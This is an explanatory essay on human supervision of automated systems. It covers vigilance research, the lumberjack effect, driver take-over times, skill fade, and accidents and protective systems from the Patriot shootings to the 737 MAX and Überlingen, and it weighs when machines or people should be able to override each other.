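### Watching for rare events

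The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well people keep watch in the 1940s, after radar operators on anti-submarine patrols began to miss signals late in their shifts. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour the pointer jumped two steps, and the volunteers had to press a key each time they saw this happen. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the other three.

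Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour. His volunteers did better than that suggests, since they were still catching nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But a jump came every two and a half minutes on average, whereas an automatic plant may run for months without a serious fault. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

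When an automatic aid directs people's attention, they may stop looking elsewhere. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) reports an experiment in simulated air traffic control, where a simple aid highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other and a second aid did more of the task. Participants were worse at noticing the second aid's failure when the highlighting also failed. They seem to have relied on the highlights to show them where to look.

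### Taking back a task

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested what happens when an aid stops working. Participants chose routes with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, at levels ranging from no help to full automation. When the program failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide for themselves, probably because they had been taking in the program's choices passively instead of working through the problem.

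More automation generally gives better results while it works and worse results when it fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two others that covered 18 experiments. The meta-analysis used a scale from −1, if performance consistently got worse as automation increased, to +1, if it consistently improved. The average was +0.51 in normal running and −0.34 after the automation failed.

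The contrast was larger in six experiments where the machine went from presenting information to choosing the action, with averages of +0.68 and −0.90. This suggests that people should keep making some decisions if they may have to take over. But only two of the six measured what happened after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence.

A larger weakness is that most participants were students doing simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and that those four show little sign of the effect.

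Jamieson and Skraaning's results come from realistic nuclear control rooms. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, while operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the plant, had experts examine each of the 17 probable cases they found, and concluded that the predicted loss of performance had not occurred. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports a test of licensed crews using a computer that helped them carry out procedures. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

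Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. A valve failed, but the computer helping the crews kept working throughout. Each condition had only eight crews, so the study could have missed a real difference. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked the crews which readings mattered rather than what the readings were. The crews' own ratings also fitted the lumberjack effect.

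The objection about the valve is strong. The experiment shows that a working aid did not make crews noticeably worse at handling a broken plant, but it cannot show how they would manage if the aid itself failed. Skilled crews may still do better than students, because they know the plant well and share the work. But Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also tested expert operators in a complex simulation and confirmed some of the laboratory results. It is therefore still unclear whether the lumberjack effect holds for experts.

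### Taking over a car

Driving studies provide many more measurements. At Level 3 automation, drivers may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, almost all of them done in simulators. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, these averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres in that mean time.

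Drivers tend to use the time they have. The longest average response time comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they had been holding a device or looking at another task.

The average is a poor guide to safety, because a system also has to work for slow drivers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over control, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Take-over times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these times followed a lognormal distribution, a typical curve with such a tail, about one driver in 12 would take more than seven seconds and one in 100 more than ten. Many experiments allow seven seconds or less. Some drivers in the experiment may have been slow only because nothing seemed urgent.

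Four manufacturers reported 1,143 take-overs on real roads, with a mean take-over time of only 1.14 seconds, but the drivers were testers whose job was to watch the road. Simulator experiments can also make people look quicker than they would be in ordinary use. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants faced nine take-overs, each within a minute of the automation starting, whereas an owner might wait months for the first one. Martens and Zhang also note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that take-over time does not measure how well the driver then drives.

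At Level 2, drivers must keep watching the road. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine studies that disagree about whether drivers look away more often at this level. According to Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, pilots may have several minutes to diagnose a problem and are trained on new systems, while drivers may have seconds and usually get no training.

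### Skills that fade

Bainbridge predicted that an operator who was out of practice might make a process oscillate when taking over. Strauch describes an accident that closely fits this prediction. In 2006 the officer on watch on a cruise ship found it turning more and more sharply under automatic steering. He switched to manual steering, but his corrections made the ship swing more and more widely. It heeled 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. Lack of practice was only part of the cause. The captain had entered the wrong sea conditions into the navigation system and left the bridge, so the officer did not know why the ship was turning.

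Some skills last better than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without the automation and recognising instrument failures. A supervisor who can still operate a system by hand may therefore no longer be able to tell when to take over.

Evidence from medicine suggests that skill can fade within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the AI. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

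### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software identifies aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no valid identification signal from it. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they could not easily check with anyone else because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

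On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so making them ready allowed it to fire.

A 2005 Defense Science Board report found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". That policy suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. An operator used to exercises full of real attacks would expect almost every report to be true.

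The Board recommended giving the operators more involvement and control. Having another person press a button would have added little by itself. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado decided to fire mainly because of the incorrect label. A radio link to people tracking the aircraft by other means would have given them a reason to doubt the label.

### Protection against the operator

If people are slow, distracted or misinformed, there is a case for letting machines overrule them. Nuclear reactors have worked this way for decades. In the most common type, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When a measurement such as pressure passes a limit, the protection system cuts the current and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds, stopping the chain reaction. Engineers call this a *trip*.

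Many plants use four separate channels for each measurement and trip the reactor when any two signal an emergency. Suppose each channel misses a real emergency 1% of the time, independently of the others. The system then fails only if at least three channels miss it, which happens about four times in a million. If each channel also has a 1% chance of giving a false signal at a given moment, the chance of a false trip is about six in 10,000. This is much better than a single channel in both respects, unless the channels share a fault.

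People can defeat automatic protection. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down and emergency pumps started automatically. A valve had stuck open and the core was losing water, but the operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water, and cut the flow. About half the core melted. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators had disabled several protective signals before the test that destroyed the reactor.

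Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have had a protective control, the *automatic ground-collision avoidance system*, that can take over the flying. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his F-16 out of a dive that had exceeded 600 knots. At that speed, an aircraft in a 60-degree dive loses about 270 metres of height every second.

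By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence for the system, because an unconscious pilot cannot use an override. The designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to staying out of the pilot's way, and third to preventing collisions. The system therefore waits until the last moment, when few pilots would still be diving on purpose, and a conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch.

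### The Boeing 737 MAX

A control that overruled pilots caused two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed the nose pointing too far above the direction of flight. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

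On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. In March 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The pilots did have an override, a pair of switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash had used them and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail's hand wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

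Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. As Hollnagel and Dekker point out, the company insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and it had not told pilots or airlines that the software existed. The warning meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft.

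MCAS differed from the F-16's system mainly in the cost of a false alarm. Overruling someone is worthwhile if

*hpL* > *f*(1 − *p*)*C*,

where *p* is the chance that the person is making a dangerous mistake, *h* is the chance that the machine then prevents the harm, and *L* is the size of that harm. On the other side, *f* is the chance that the machine intervenes when the person is right, and *C* is the harm this does. A needless pull-up in an F-16 usually does little harm. A needless trip costs a power company perhaps a day's output. A needless push towards the ground can kill everyone on board.

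Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots raise the nose dangerously on one flight in a million, and the software always prevents a crash when they do. If a false reading sets off the software on one flight in 100,000, and a fifth of those flights crash, the software prevents one crash and causes two in every million flights.

Boeing's revised version makes both *f* and *C* smaller. It compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It pushes only once for each event, and never harder than the pilots can pull. US regulators approved it in November 2020 and required simulator training for pilots.

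### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft are about to come too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

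A controller in Zurich was late to notice that a Tupolev and a 757 were on course to collide. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had shut down his visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. He told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, its onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed it to climb, while the 757's instructed the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his order because he had no display of the TCAS instructions. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on both planes, most of them children.

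The table shows what would have happened if each crew had followed one source or the other. The controller had given the 757 no new order, so following him would have meant staying level.

| | 757 follows TCAS and descends | 757 follows the controller and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | They separate | They separate |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | They collide | They separate |

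If both crews had obeyed the controller, or both had obeyed TCAS, everyone would have survived. They needed a clear rule about whether the controller or TCAS had priority, but the rules in force were ambiguous. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in 2001 after a similar conflict, and about 100 people were injured.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller orders the opposite, unless this would endanger the aircraft. Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it has newer information than a controller's radar screen and coordinates both aircraft at once. The controller still directs traffic in the minutes before a conflict, when there is time to consider other aircraft and the weather, so TCAS has priority for less than a minute and over a single decision.

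### Helping the supervisor

A supervisor who has enough time can still be useful, and practice can make the job easier. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had already experienced one take-over in an experiment responded faster to the next, so even a little practice seems to help with a familiar event. In 2013 US aviation regulators encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Operators can also learn general methods for diagnosing faults, including faults that no simulator can reproduce. Practice becomes harder to justify as a system improves, but Bainbridge noted that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little experience on the job.

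Displays can help by showing what the machine is doing and what it will do next. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should focus mainly on this, because accidents also happen when automation works as designed but the crew does not understand it. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, describes benefits of this openness in an experiment with an imperfect air traffic control aid. But displays take effort to read. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer advice made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She thought that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a speed and by methods that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

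Alarms can work well against fading attention. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts cut drivers' take-over times by 64.7%, compared with 14.8% for displays projected in the driver's line of sight. But an alarm does not always show people what is wrong. Strauch describes an oil pipeline that burst in Michigan in 2010 and set off alarms in the control room almost at once. For 17 hours the operators blamed the alarms on a gap in the flow of oil, and they restarted the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out through the break. Too many false alarms can also lead people to silence the alarms altogether, as a train crew did before a 1987 crash that killed 16 people.

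Engineers can also give the supervisor more time. Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. A driver who is likely to need four seconds might get seven. Drivers may take a much longer warning for a false alarm. German nuclear plants go further. For the first 30 minutes of an accident anticipated in the plant's design, automatic systems are meant to control it without any action by the operators, which protects the plant from hasty decisions as well as slow ones.

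### Where an override helps

People cannot override an automatic system in time when harm is seconds away, as in the final voltage cascade of the Iberian blackout, even if they have an override button. When there is more time, the value of an override depends on how well people use it.

The inequality for MCAS also applies to a person who overrules a machine. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous mistake in one decision out of 1,000, and its supervisor stops 60% of these mistakes. If wrongly stopping a good decision does as much harm as letting a bad one through, the supervisor does more good than harm only if they stop fewer than about 0.06% of the good decisions. If the machine makes a tenth as many mistakes, the limit falls to 0.006%. Few supervisors could be that selective, particularly as they get less practice.

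The first limit is much higher if stopping is nearly harmless. If a false stop does a thousandth as much harm as a missed mistake, the limit rises from 0.06% to about 60%, so even a supervisor who often stops the system needlessly is useful. This is a good argument for stop buttons on factory robots and for letting operators trip a reactor whenever they are worried.

It also suggests giving people an override that works only in the safe direction, as on the oil well with the pressure controller. Reactor operators can shut the plant down at any time, but they should not be able to block an automatic shutdown on their own judgement. After Three Mile Island, US plants adopted written conditions that operators must check before reducing emergency cooling.

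An aircraft in flight has no direction that is always safe, since climbing can be as dangerous as descending. Pilots therefore need a way to switch off a protective control that has gone wrong, and it has to work at the speeds and heights where they would use it. Boeing provided switches to turn off the control, but they were not a workable remedy at the speed and height of the Ethiopian flight.
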